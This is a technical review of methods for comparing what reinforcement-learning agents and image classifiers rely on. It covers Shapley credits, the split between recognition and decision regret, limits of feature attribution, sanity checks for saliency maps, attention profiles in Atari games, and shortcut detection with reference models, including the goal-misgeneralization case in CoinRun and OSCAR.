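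A more varied pool also helps with conditional draws. If the marker is wrong in 20% of the pool's episodes, then when the coin and marker are both on the right, A's conditional credits are 0.35 for the coin and 0.15 for the marker, and B's are 0.15 and 0.35. The pool should also be the same for both agents. SVERL uses the states that each policy visits, so two policies could get different credits because they visit different states.

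Conditional draws also make the average of a feature's signed behaviour or prediction credits uninformative. Beechey and colleagues prove that, for every policy, both averages are zero over the states the policy visits. In their road-sign example, the sign's direction gets +0.25 for a right turn at the first junction, where the car turns right, and −0.25 for a right turn at the second, where it turns left. Outcome credits don't have to cancel, but Beechey and colleagues leave open how useful averaging them is.

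The other limit is computation, because an exact calculation averages over every state for each group of features. Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the practical limit for exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the payoff for any group of features and another to estimate the credits. In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error against exact outcome credits fell below 0.01. They also trained the networks to explain behaviour in a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training stabilised after about a million updates, but there were no exact values to check the results against. For images, it is sensible to treat whole objects as features, which reduces the computation and makes the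 credits easier to read.

### Recognition and decision errors

Shapley credits show which input feature accounts for B's failures, but not where in the network things go wrong. The early layers may discard the coin's position, or they may preserve it and the later layers may make no use of it. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these cases. They split an agent into a recognition policy $\rho_0$, which turns an image into a shorter internal code, and a decision policy $\pi_0$, which turns the code into an action. Regret is the amount by which an agent's return falls short of the best possible return $V^*$, and it has two parts:

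$$V^*-V(\rho_0,\pi_0)=\underbrace{V^*-\max_{\pi}V(\rho_0,\pi)}_{\text{recognition regret}}+\underbrace{\max_{\pi}V(\rho_0,\pi)-V(\rho_0,\pi_0)}_{\text{decision regret}}.$$

Recognition regret is the return an agent would still lose if it made the best possible decisions based on its internal code. Decision regret is the rest of the loss. In a three-state example, the best possible return is 4.263. If the recognition policy guesses at random 10% of the time, no decision policy can get more than 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the decision policy also acts at random 10% of the time, the return falls to 3.680, so the decision regret is 0.312.

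Two agents in the same environment share the same $V^*$, so the gap in return between them is the difference in their recognition regrets plus the difference in their decision regrets. Suppose again that the marker is wrong in 20% of episodes, so that B earns 0.8 on average. If B's internal code contains only the marker's direction, no decision policy using that code can average more than 0.8, and B's regret of 0.2 is all recognition regret. If the code also contains the coin's position, the 0.2 is all decision regret. B's actions and Shapley credits are the same in both cases, but the whole network needs retraining in the first case and only its last layers in the second.

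Hüyük and colleagues estimate the two parts for agents that fail in a new environment. They freeze the recognition policy, retrain the decision policy in the new environment, and count the improvement as decision regret. The additional improvement from training both policies there is recognition regret. In one experiment, agents had to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small maze. During training the colour of the key and door indicated where the door was, but in the test both were always grey. The researchers scaled rewards so that regret could not exceed 1. Agents that saw the maze unaltered during training had a regret of 0.911 in the test, of which 0.647 was decision regret. For other agents, the researchers added false doors so that only the colour revealed the real one. Their regret was 0.837, of which 0.607 was recognition regret. Agents that saw every key and door as grey during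 training had no regret. The pattern fits the theory, but each figure is a mean of only five runs with a wide spread. The first group's recognition regret was 0.264, with a standard deviation of 0.388.

The first group's problem seemed to be too much irrelevant detail in the code, so the researchers then reduced the code below its original 64 channels. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose because the agents now relied on colour, and total regret did not improve.

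Low recognition regret also doesn't show that the code contains the right feature. If the marker pointed away from the coin in every test episode, a retrained decision policy could earn 1 by moving away from the marker, and a code containing only the marker would have zero recognition regret. Similarly, in Hüyük and colleagues' worked example, a recognition policy that reads only a clock in the corner of the image has no recognition regret in the test, because the best sequence of actions there happens to follow a fixed timetable.

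### Limits on what attributions can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for neural networks, using a Shapley credit to predict what would happen if the feature changed a little can be no better than guessing. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its average output over some set of baseline inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

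The problem appears even with a single feature. Completeness then sets the attribution to $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline, regardless of the slope of $f$ at $x$. A function that climbs steeply through $x$ gets zero attribution if its average equals $f(x)$, while one that is flat around $x$ gets a large attribution if it is much lower elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, with any number of features, any attribution for a feature can occur in some model together with any response of the output as that feature varies near $x$. Someone who uses only the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature therefore can't beat a coin toss in the worst case, because the rates at which they correctly identify rising and falling models add up to at most 1. The proof needs baseline inputs some distance from $x$ and a class of models that includes simple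 piecewise linear functions. Both requirements are normally met for neural networks.

These are worst cases, and trained networks might not produce them. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions reveal which direction of change in a feature raises the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on the three image datasets. So two policies may respond differently to small changes in a feature even if their credits for it are equal, or respond the same way even if the credits differ.

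*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The proof assumes only that equally good models use the features differently. The coin agents, for example, are equally good in training, but the coin matters more to A and the marker matters more to B, so a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know which feature matters for the task, but much less of one when comparing policies, where the aim is to describe A and B separately.

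The division of the gap among features also stays exact however the policies respond to small changes, because it is an accounting identity about returns. But a feature's credit doesn't reliably predict the effect of a change that nobody has tried, unless the model is linear. A gradient reliably describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, many times if necessary. In their example, a user wants to know whether a watermark of ten pixels affects a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of 1% more than nine times in ten, with no false alarms. The marker in the coin example has only two positions, so one extra run in each test state is enough.

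## Turning saliency maps into profiles that can be compared

The coin game has one marker to flip, but a typical Atari agent receives frames of 84 by 84 pixels with several moving objects. To learn what such an agent relies on, researchers often start with saliency maps. They look at the maps for a few frames and describe a strategy that would explain the bright regions. Two agents are hard to compare this way, because each map covers a single frame and the description depends on who is looking.

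### Claims without tests

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check these descriptions. They found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, in 11 of the 90 papers they examined. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was just more saliency maps from other runs. Some claims would be hard to test at all, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

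Atrey and colleagues then tested three descriptions themselves. They used ToyBox, a set of Atari games that lets a researcher change the game's state, such as a brick's position, before the program draws the screen. The agent therefore gets a normal-looking frame rather than one with a blurred or blacked-out patch.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets above it. One saliency map was bright around a tunnel, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the map should be about as bright around a tunnel elsewhere. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel's saliency fell for shifts to the left and rose for shifts to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness depended on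 where the tunnel was, so it is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, perhaps because the agent used it to keep its place in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency hardly changed. For all three saliency methods, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was no stronger than 0.29. The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but they were almost no help in predicting which changes to it would do the most harm, which someone forecasting a performance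 gap needs to know.

The third description came from watching the maps, in which enemies near the player seemed brighter. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. A different method, which blurs parts of the image, did show slightly higher saliency for nearer enemies, but that pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need a separate test.

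### Sanity checks

A saliency map may also depend little on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this in image classifiers. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redraws the map each time. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so it can memorize its training images but can't learn how images relate to their correct labels. A map that looks much the same after either change can't explain what that change removed.

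Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back, gave nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomization, the object's outline was still visible, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer resembled the original, a difference that a person looking at the map could easily have missed.

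Layer-wise relevance propagation also has this weakness. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that its maps do not depend on the parameters of the later layers. A common version of the method passes back only positive contributions. Its maps can look sensible and do well in occlusion tests while remaining insensitive to randomized weights, and *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory of how this happens.

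Two policies that differ mainly in their later layers may have nearly identical relevance maps but behave very differently. This can happen when a researcher freezes an agent's recognition policy and retrains only its decision policy.

### Earlier measurements of attention

Two groups had already turned saliency maps into numbers that could be compared across networks. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) measured how much relevance fell on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel in Breakout. They divided each object's relevance per pixel by the average for the whole frame, so a value above 1 means the object received more relevance than its area alone would give it. They saved 200 snapshots from each of six training runs and tested every snapshot on the same frames.

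Relevance rose first on the ball, then on the paddle, and on the tunnel after about 50 of the 200 training periods. In a network with one fewer fully connected layer, relevance was concentrated on the ball and paddle very early but never became high on the tunnel. This network returned the ball only about three times in four, and its play stayed below human level. The two networks are suitable for comparison because they differ in both profile and performance. However, relevance on the tunnel may have stayed low because the smaller network rarely kept the ball in play long enough to benefit from a tunnel.

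Lapuschkin and colleagues had stronger evidence that two image classifiers relied on different things, because they edited the images to confirm what the heat maps suggested. Both classifiers recognized horses well. For some horse photographs, the heat map of a deep network centred on the horse and rider, while that of an older type of classifier centred on a source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting the tag out weakened the older classifier's decision and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

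In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), Guo, Zhang and colleagues compared the saliency maps of agents playing six Atari games with the gaze of expert players. They computed saliency by blurring one small area at a time. They also trained a network on eye-tracking data to predict where a person would look in any frame, including frames that only agents reach. Maps from agents that differed only in their seed had an average correlation of 0.924. This consistency is reassuring for comparisons between policies, though attention varied much more between seeds in Konda's transformers.

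The correlation between agents' maps and human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. During training, this similarity rose and fell with the score, with an average correlation of 0.81. That correlation is less impressive than it looks because anything that develops steadily as an agent improves will track its score. Across trained agents from several other algorithms, the average correlation was 0.63 over five games.

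Guo and colleagues also used gaze to explain mistakes. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents' maps were less like human gaze in these frames than in ordinary ones, and in one example the agent failed to attend to an enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were more like human gaze in these frames, so Guo and colleagues inferred that the agents had noticed the ghosts and made bad decisions anyway. But a ghost is usually beside the player just before a death, which could draw human and machine attention to the same spot. A fairer test would compare these frames with ones in which a ghost was equally close but the agent escaped. Gaze is also an imperfect standard, because people can remember an object without looking at it.

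### The h-profile

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine this kind of measurement with behavioural tests. Their measure, the hierarchical attention profile or h-profile, gives each agent one number per object. For an Atari game, they compute it as follows:

1. Label the pixels that belong to each object. In Breakout the objects are the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the displayed score.
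2. Choose 50 inputs in which every object is present and none overlap. Each input is a stack of four consecutive frames, and every agent gets the same 50.
3. Pass relevance from the network's output back to its last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons. Keep the smallest group of neurons that carries at least 90% of the total.
4. Pass relevance from each of these neurons back to the pixels and add it up within each object.
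5. Weight each neuron's result by that neuron's own relevance, add the results together, and average over the 50 inputs.

In symbols, the profile value for object $o$ is

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{k\in S(x)}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o(x)}R^{(k)}_p(x),$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $S(x)$ is the group of neurons kept for input $x$, and $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output. $P_o(x)$ is the set of pixels belonging to the object, and $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the relevance of pixel $p$ to neuron $k$.

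Suppose three hidden neurons carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the relevance in one frame of the coin game. The first two together reach 90%, so the third is left out. Suppose also that 80% of the first neuron's relevance is on the coin and 20% on the marker, while 10% of the second's is on the coin and 90% on the marker. The coin then gets $0.6\times0.8+0.3\times0.1=0.51$ and the marker gets $0.6\times0.2+0.3\times0.9=0.39$.

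Tracing relevance through individual neurons changes the profile little. Each step of relevance propagation is linear in the relevance it passes back, so keeping all the neurons would give the same profile as summing an ordinary relevance map by object. The 90% rule mainly saves computation and removes some noise. The profile therefore has the same weaknesses as the underlying maps, including the insensitivity to later layers that Sixt and colleagues found. For the games, Beylier and colleagues use the version of relevance propagation that passes back only positive contributions.

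Unlike Lapuschkin's measure, the h-profile doesn't divide by area, so large objects tend to get larger values. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the ball's size in a version of Pong, the ball received substantially more attention even before training. A profile with 60% on the bricks therefore doesn't show that the bricks matter more than the ball. Comparing one agent's 60% with another's 20% on the same frames is safer, because each object is the same size for both agents.

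The fixed inputs come from trained and untrained agents of one algorithm, A2C, so other agents' profiles are based partly on situations those agents might not reach. Beylier and colleagues checked whether this affected the profiles in Breakout by collecting new inputs at each measurement. The profiles at the end of training were similar, although some intermediate values differed for two of the algorithms.

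Choosing the labels is harder. An object that nobody labels can't appear in the profile, even if the policy fails because it uses that object as a shortcut. It is also difficult to assign a set of pixels to a relation, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, or to a property, such as the ball's speed.

To test whether groups of agents have different profiles, Beylier and colleagues use a method called analysis of similarities, or ANOSIM. It computes the distance between every pair of profiles and ranks the distances from smallest to largest. With $n$ agents, the test statistic is

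$$R=\frac{\bar r_{\text{between}}-\bar r_{\text{within}}}{n(n-1)/4},$$

where $\bar r_{\text{between}}$ is the average rank for pairs from different groups and $\bar r_{\text{within}}$ is the average for pairs from the same group. $R$ is 1 if every pair from different groups is farther apart than every pair from the same group, and about 0 if the grouping makes no difference. Shuffling the group labels many times shows how large $R$ would be by chance.

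Because $R$ uses ranks, it measures how cleanly the groups separate, not how far apart they are. If the agents within each group had almost identical profiles, a one-percentage-point difference between the groups could give an $R$ of 1. Judging whether a difference is large enough to matter requires the profile values.

### Four algorithms and the colour of the bricks

The first case study compares four learning algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, with ten agents per algorithm in each game. Two of the algorithms, A2C and PPO, learn from the agent's most recent play. The other two, DQN and QR-DQN, store past play in a memory called a replay buffer and learn from samples of it. All four used the same network architecture, but their training settings differed as well as their learning rules.

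The profiles separated clearly by algorithm. $R$ was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in each game, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles.

In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN agents finished training with about 60% of their profile on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues tested whether this mattered by changing the colour of the bricks and measuring

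$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{changed}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}},$$

where $r$ is an agent's average reward over ten episodes. A value of 0 means no loss, and −1 means that the agent scored nothing. The values for DQN and QR-DQN approached −1 during training, while those for A2C and PPO stayed near 0. Changing the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

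This result is the best evidence in the three case studies that the profiles show what agents rely on. When the researchers changed the object identified from the profiles, the agents with high values for it failed, while a control change did no harm. The result also explains a performance gap that testing in the original game would miss, since A2C, PPO and QR-DQN all scored about 400 there.

However, attention to the bricks can't be the whole reason for DQN's lower score in the original game. DQN scored only about 200, but QR-DQN scored twice as much with a similar share of its profile on the bricks. The colour test also doesn't show what the agents used the bricks for. They might have followed the pattern of missing bricks, or the new colour might have disrupted the network's processing of the whole frame. Rearranging bricks without changing their colour would help separate these explanations.

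Only four algorithms were compared, so something else that DQN and QR-DQN share could cause both the brick-heavy profile and the fragility. Beylier and colleagues therefore varied the size of the replay buffer from 100 to a million stored steps. The bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60% as the buffer grew. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks, even when their scores in the original game were similar. This strengthens the link for DQN, although each setting had only three agents and the buffer could affect profile and robustness separately. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and Beylier and colleagues suggest that other factors contribute to its sensitivity.

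### Rewards and the second ball

For the second case study, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong. The baseline has one ball and rewards an agent for scoring points. The distractor version adds a second ball that gives no reward. In the dual version, the agent gains 1 each time it hits the second ball and loses 1 each time it misses. They trained 50 A2C agents on each version.

Agents from the distractor version had more attention on the first ball, and agents from the dual version had more on the second. The two groups' profiles separated almost completely, with $R=0.97$. Beylier and colleagues attribute this separation to the rewards. However, the versions also differ in how the second ball moves. It bounces off the opponent's paddle in the distractor version and passes through it in the dual version, which could account for part of the difference in profiles.

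In the behavioural test, 20 agents from each version went through 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of their profile. Those from the distractor version sometimes went for the second ball, even though it earned them nothing, and their profiles also showed some attention to it. The profiles therefore reflected a wasteful habit that the score alone might not reveal.

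This test supports a narrower conclusion than the brick test. It shows that the profile agrees with what agents pursue, but an agent can rely on an object without pursuing it. For example, a driver watches other cars to avoid hitting them. To measure reliance on the second ball, a researcher could remove or move it in a frame and record whether the agent's next action changes. A change would indicate reliance whether the agent was chasing the ball or avoiding it.

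Beylier and colleagues also trained 20 new agents per version with the balls' colours swapped, and the profiles kept the same pattern. So the preference for one ball doesn't arise just because its brightness affects the saliency method. But because these agents trained with the swapped colours from the start, the experiment doesn't show whether a trained agent tells the balls apart by colour or by movement.

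### Fixed and moving buttons

The third case study uses a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the colour of a screen indicates which of four buttons the arm must press. The agent receives camera images and proprioception (information about the arm itself, such as its joint angles). If the buttons never move, the agent can learn to reach each one from proprioception alone.

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres. After 50 million training steps, the agents trained with moving buttons attended significantly more to the buttons (p = 0.009), a large difference of 1.31 standard deviations. Beylier and colleagues suggest that the agents with fixed buttons had overfitted to proprioception, relying on information that is enough only while the buttons stay still.

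That is a plausible reading, but this case study has the weakest behavioural evidence of the three. Moving the buttons during training changes what an agent learns, so the comparison shows that the environment affects the profile, but not how much the original agents rely on knowing where their arm is. To test that, one could move the buttons after training agents with fixed ones and record whether the arm still reaches for the old positions. The agents trained with moving buttons also scored far lower, averaging −4.5 against 76.4, so their profiles could differ partly because they had not mastered the task.

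### When saliency methods disagree

Different saliency methods can highlight different objects for the same agent, partly because they measure different things. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which White traps two black pieces with a bishop move. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's prospects worse whatever White plays, so a method that measures changes in expected reward highlights the queen. Removing one of Black's pawns makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a method that measures changes across all moves highlights that pawn, although it is irrelevant to the move White chose.

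Their own method, SARFA, tries to isolate the chosen action. It first converts the expected rewards of all actions into probabilities. Let $\Delta p$ be the amount by which removing a feature lowers the chosen action's probability. Let $K$ measure how little the removal changes the balance among the other actions, where 1 means no change and values near 0 mean a large one. The saliency of the feature is

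$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p},$$

which is high only if $K$ and $\Delta p$ are both high. In a test with 40 chess players, the players solved 57% of puzzles without a map and 72% with a SARFA map. With maps from two older methods they solved 41% and 25%, so a map that answers the wrong question can be worse than none.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested five saliency methods on DQN agents in four games. The test started with a completely obscured frame, uncovered the pixels in the order each method ranked them, and measured how quickly the agent's original output returned. Covering patches of the image worked best for finding what affects an agent's estimate of its future reward, and SARFA worked best for finding what affects its choice of action. The results also depended on whether the test obscured pixels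 with black or with random colours.

None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the game's displayed score, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The score can be a good guide to how the game is going without affecting the agent's next move. SVERL separates credit for behaviour from credit for prediction for this reason.

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and blurring. With every method, the bricks dominated the profiles of DQN and QR-DQN, and the preferred ball in Pong was the same. The sizes of the differences were less consistent. SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and PPO than the other methods. For the arm, gradients also showed more attention to moving buttons than to fixed ones, but the difference was not statistically conclusive.

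The methods disagreed most about the background. In Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring all put more than 60% of their saliency outside the labelled objects, while relevance propagation put most of its saliency on the objects. Beylier and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer relevance propagation, but a map can look clean without being accurate, as guided backpropagation shows. A difference between two policies that appears under several methods is more trustworthy than the exact share that any one method assigns to an object.

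Agreement among these four methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. For the three replications, Beylier and colleagues measured effects on the last hidden layer rather than the output, so the scores leave out the final step from that layer to an action. In A2C and PPO, the same layer also feeds the estimate of future reward, so a feature that affects only this estimate can get a high score. The main method includes the output layer, but Sixt and colleagues found that relevance maps depend very little on later layers. All four methods could therefore miss the same difference between two policies if it arises at the end of the network. Changing the object in the game and recording what each agent does would reveal this difference, because the action depends on every layer.

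## Detecting a shortcut by comparison with a reference model

The share of an attribution profile that falls on one object is hard to interpret alone. An agent may have 10% of its attribution on the displayed score because it uses the score, or because the saliency method assigns about that much to every bright object. To help distinguish these cases, researchers compare the agent with a reference model trained so that it either certainly uses the suspected cue or has no reason to learn it.

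### Hint pixels in Atari games

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained both agents that could use a shortcut and control agents that could not. They added a few pixels to the top of every frame in three Atari games. These pixels encoded a strong expert's most likely move for the "overfit" agents and were random for the control agents. Both kinds of agent learned by imitating the expert, so the overfit agents could read its likely move from the added pixels, while the control agents had to use the game itself. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

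They then blurred one small patch of the frame at a time and measured

$$S=\tfrac12\,\bigl\|\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\bigr\|^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores before the softmax, $I$ is the original frame and $I'$ is the blurred one. In all three games, the maps of the two kinds of agent clearly differed. The control agents matter here because they had the same kind of pixels on the screen. Any saliency that the pixels attract just by being small and bright should appear in both maps, so the difference between the maps comes from the information in the pixels.

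Greydanus and colleagues also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 35.5% picked the control agent and 48.4% picked the overfit one. With maps, 58.1% picked the control agent and 25.8% picked the overfit one. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement may come from watching twice. The test was also easy, because the hints were artificial and in a known place. Scrambling the hints during play would measure reliance on them directly, and should ruin the overfit agent's score while leaving the control agent's unchanged.

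### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, had a shortcut in its ordinary design. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

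Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Formally, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low but its behaviour is more probable under a model of agents pursuing some reward than under a model of unoptimized policies. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is intractable for a game as large as CoinRun, so the evidence there has to come from behaviour.

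Behaviour can mislead without a reference to compare it with. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it looked for the coin about half of the time. Most coins lie on or near the path to the end, and the agent's small advantage over the baseline could come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a comparable reference, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents hit the coin slightly more often than this, so they may not have ignored it completely.

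A reference model that seeks the coin is also easy to train. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents whose training coins lay anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region in one corner of a maze, the agents kept using the location as a cue until the region was quite large. A reference model therefore needs its own test before anyone treats it as free of the shortcut.

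Attributions gave a misleading picture of what the CoinRun agents had learned instead. They suggested that the shortcut was the wall at the end of the level, but the agent's actor, which chooses actions, had learned to go right. Only the critic, which estimates future reward, had learned to value the wall. When Langosco and colleagues computed gradients for the critic, the wall was at least as bright as the coin. The critic's estimates also rose near the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference across 950 images. When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

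Someone who compared policies using the critic's map would therefore identify the wrong cue. The actor's map might not help much either, because a habit of moving right doesn't correspond to any object on the screen. Comparing it with the map of an agent that seeks coins could show that the coin is missing from the actor's map, but not what the actor relies on instead.

### OSCAR and its three models

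Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, turn the comparison into a statistical procedure for image classifiers, called OSCAR. It uses three models:

- The test model is the one under suspicion. It may have learned its task from data in which a cue, such as a person's sex, was associated with the correct label.
- The balanced model learned the same task from data in which the cue and the label were roughly unrelated.
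- The attribute model learned from the same images as the balanced model, but its task is to predict the cue.

If the test model uses the cue, its attributions should resemble the attribute model's more than the balanced model's attributions do. The procedure measures this as follows:

1. Draw an attribution map for each model on every test image. The main experiments use Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer.
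2. Divide the image into regions. These can be squares in a grid, patches that follow the edges in the images, or the labelled areas of an anatomical atlas.
3. Average the attribution within each region and rank the regions, with 1 for the most important.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all the test images. This gives one profile per model for the whole dataset.

Ranking removes differences of scale between models, and averaging over regions removes much of the pixel-level noise. Comparing ranks also doesn't require knowing what each region contains, so the method can find cues that people can't see. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't say which features reveal it.

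The last step is to correlate the profiles. Write $r_{TA}$ for the ordinary correlation between the test and attribute models' profiles, and $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ for each one's correlation with the balanced model's profile. OSCAR's pairwise correlation is just $r_{TA}$. It can be high for an innocent reason, such as all three models focusing on the middle of the image. The partial correlation removes whatever the balanced model's profile can predict from the other two profiles, then correlates the remainders. The deviation correlation removes it only from the test model's profile. In terms of ordinary correlations, they are

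$$\rho_{\text{partial}}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}},\qquad
\rho_{\text{dev}}=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{1-r_{TB}^2}}.$$

Suppose that $r_{TA}=0.8$, $r_{TB}=0.6$ and $r_{AB}=0.5$. The balanced model then accounts for $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ of the pairwise correlation $r_{TA}$. The partial correlation is 0.72 and the deviation correlation is 0.63. Each region contributes the product of its two standardized remainders to the partial correlation, and a map of these products shows where the test and attribute models agree.

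### Faces, chest X-rays and brain scans

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks in which they could control the shortcut. The first was to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The test model's 10,000 training photographs included only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours, so gender almost always predicted whether the hair was blond. They created the same imbalance between sex and fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. In ADNI, a set of brain scans, most of the men had Alzheimer's disease and most of the women didn't.

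The partial correlations were high in all three datasets. On CelebA they were about 0.96 for the ResNet50 network and 0.85 for InceptionV3. On CheXpert they were about 0.91 and 0.79, and on ADNI the one network tested had 0.89. The size and shape of the regions made almost no difference. When Achara and colleagues retrained the models with different seeds on CelebA, the pairwise and partial correlations hardly changed, while the deviation correlation varied somewhat more. For some other networks, stability depended on the attribution method. VGG16 gave steadier results with relevance propagation, and MobileNetV3 with Grad-CAM.

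They also weakened the shortcut gradually by raising the share of pattern-breaking training images from 0.5% to 40%. Accuracy in the worst group (the combination of label and sex with the lowest accuracy) rose, and the partial correlation fell. The pairwise correlation was less informative and barely changed on CheXpert, so the method needs the balanced model.

Another common check, testing whether a model's internal features encode the cue, failed here because both models encoded it. A simple classifier could recover gender from the CelebA test model's features with a score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and from the balanced model's features with a score of 0.972. Yet the balanced model was much more accurate in its worst group.

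On CelebA, the partial correlation fell below zero as the training data became more balanced, which Achara and colleagues take as a sign that the gender cues are confined to particular parts of the face. Ordinary noise could produce the same result. Suppose the test and balanced models both rely on hair, and each correlates at −0.8 with a gender model that relies on the face. Suppose also that random differences between training runs reduce the correlation between the test and balanced models to 0.8. The partial correlation is then $(-0.8+0.64)/0.36\approx-0.44$, although neither model uses gender more than the other. The expected value without a shortcut is therefore not always zero. Replacing the test model with a second balanced model, trained with another seed, would give a better baseline.

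The partial correlation also doesn't measure how far the test model departs from the balanced one. A tiny departure can give a correlation near 1 if it closely follows the attribute model. The p-values, which come from shuffling the regions, are probably too small. With a standard ResNet50, Grad-CAM produces a map of only 7 by 7 cells, which the procedure stretches over 196 or 784 grid squares, so neighbouring squares are far from independent.

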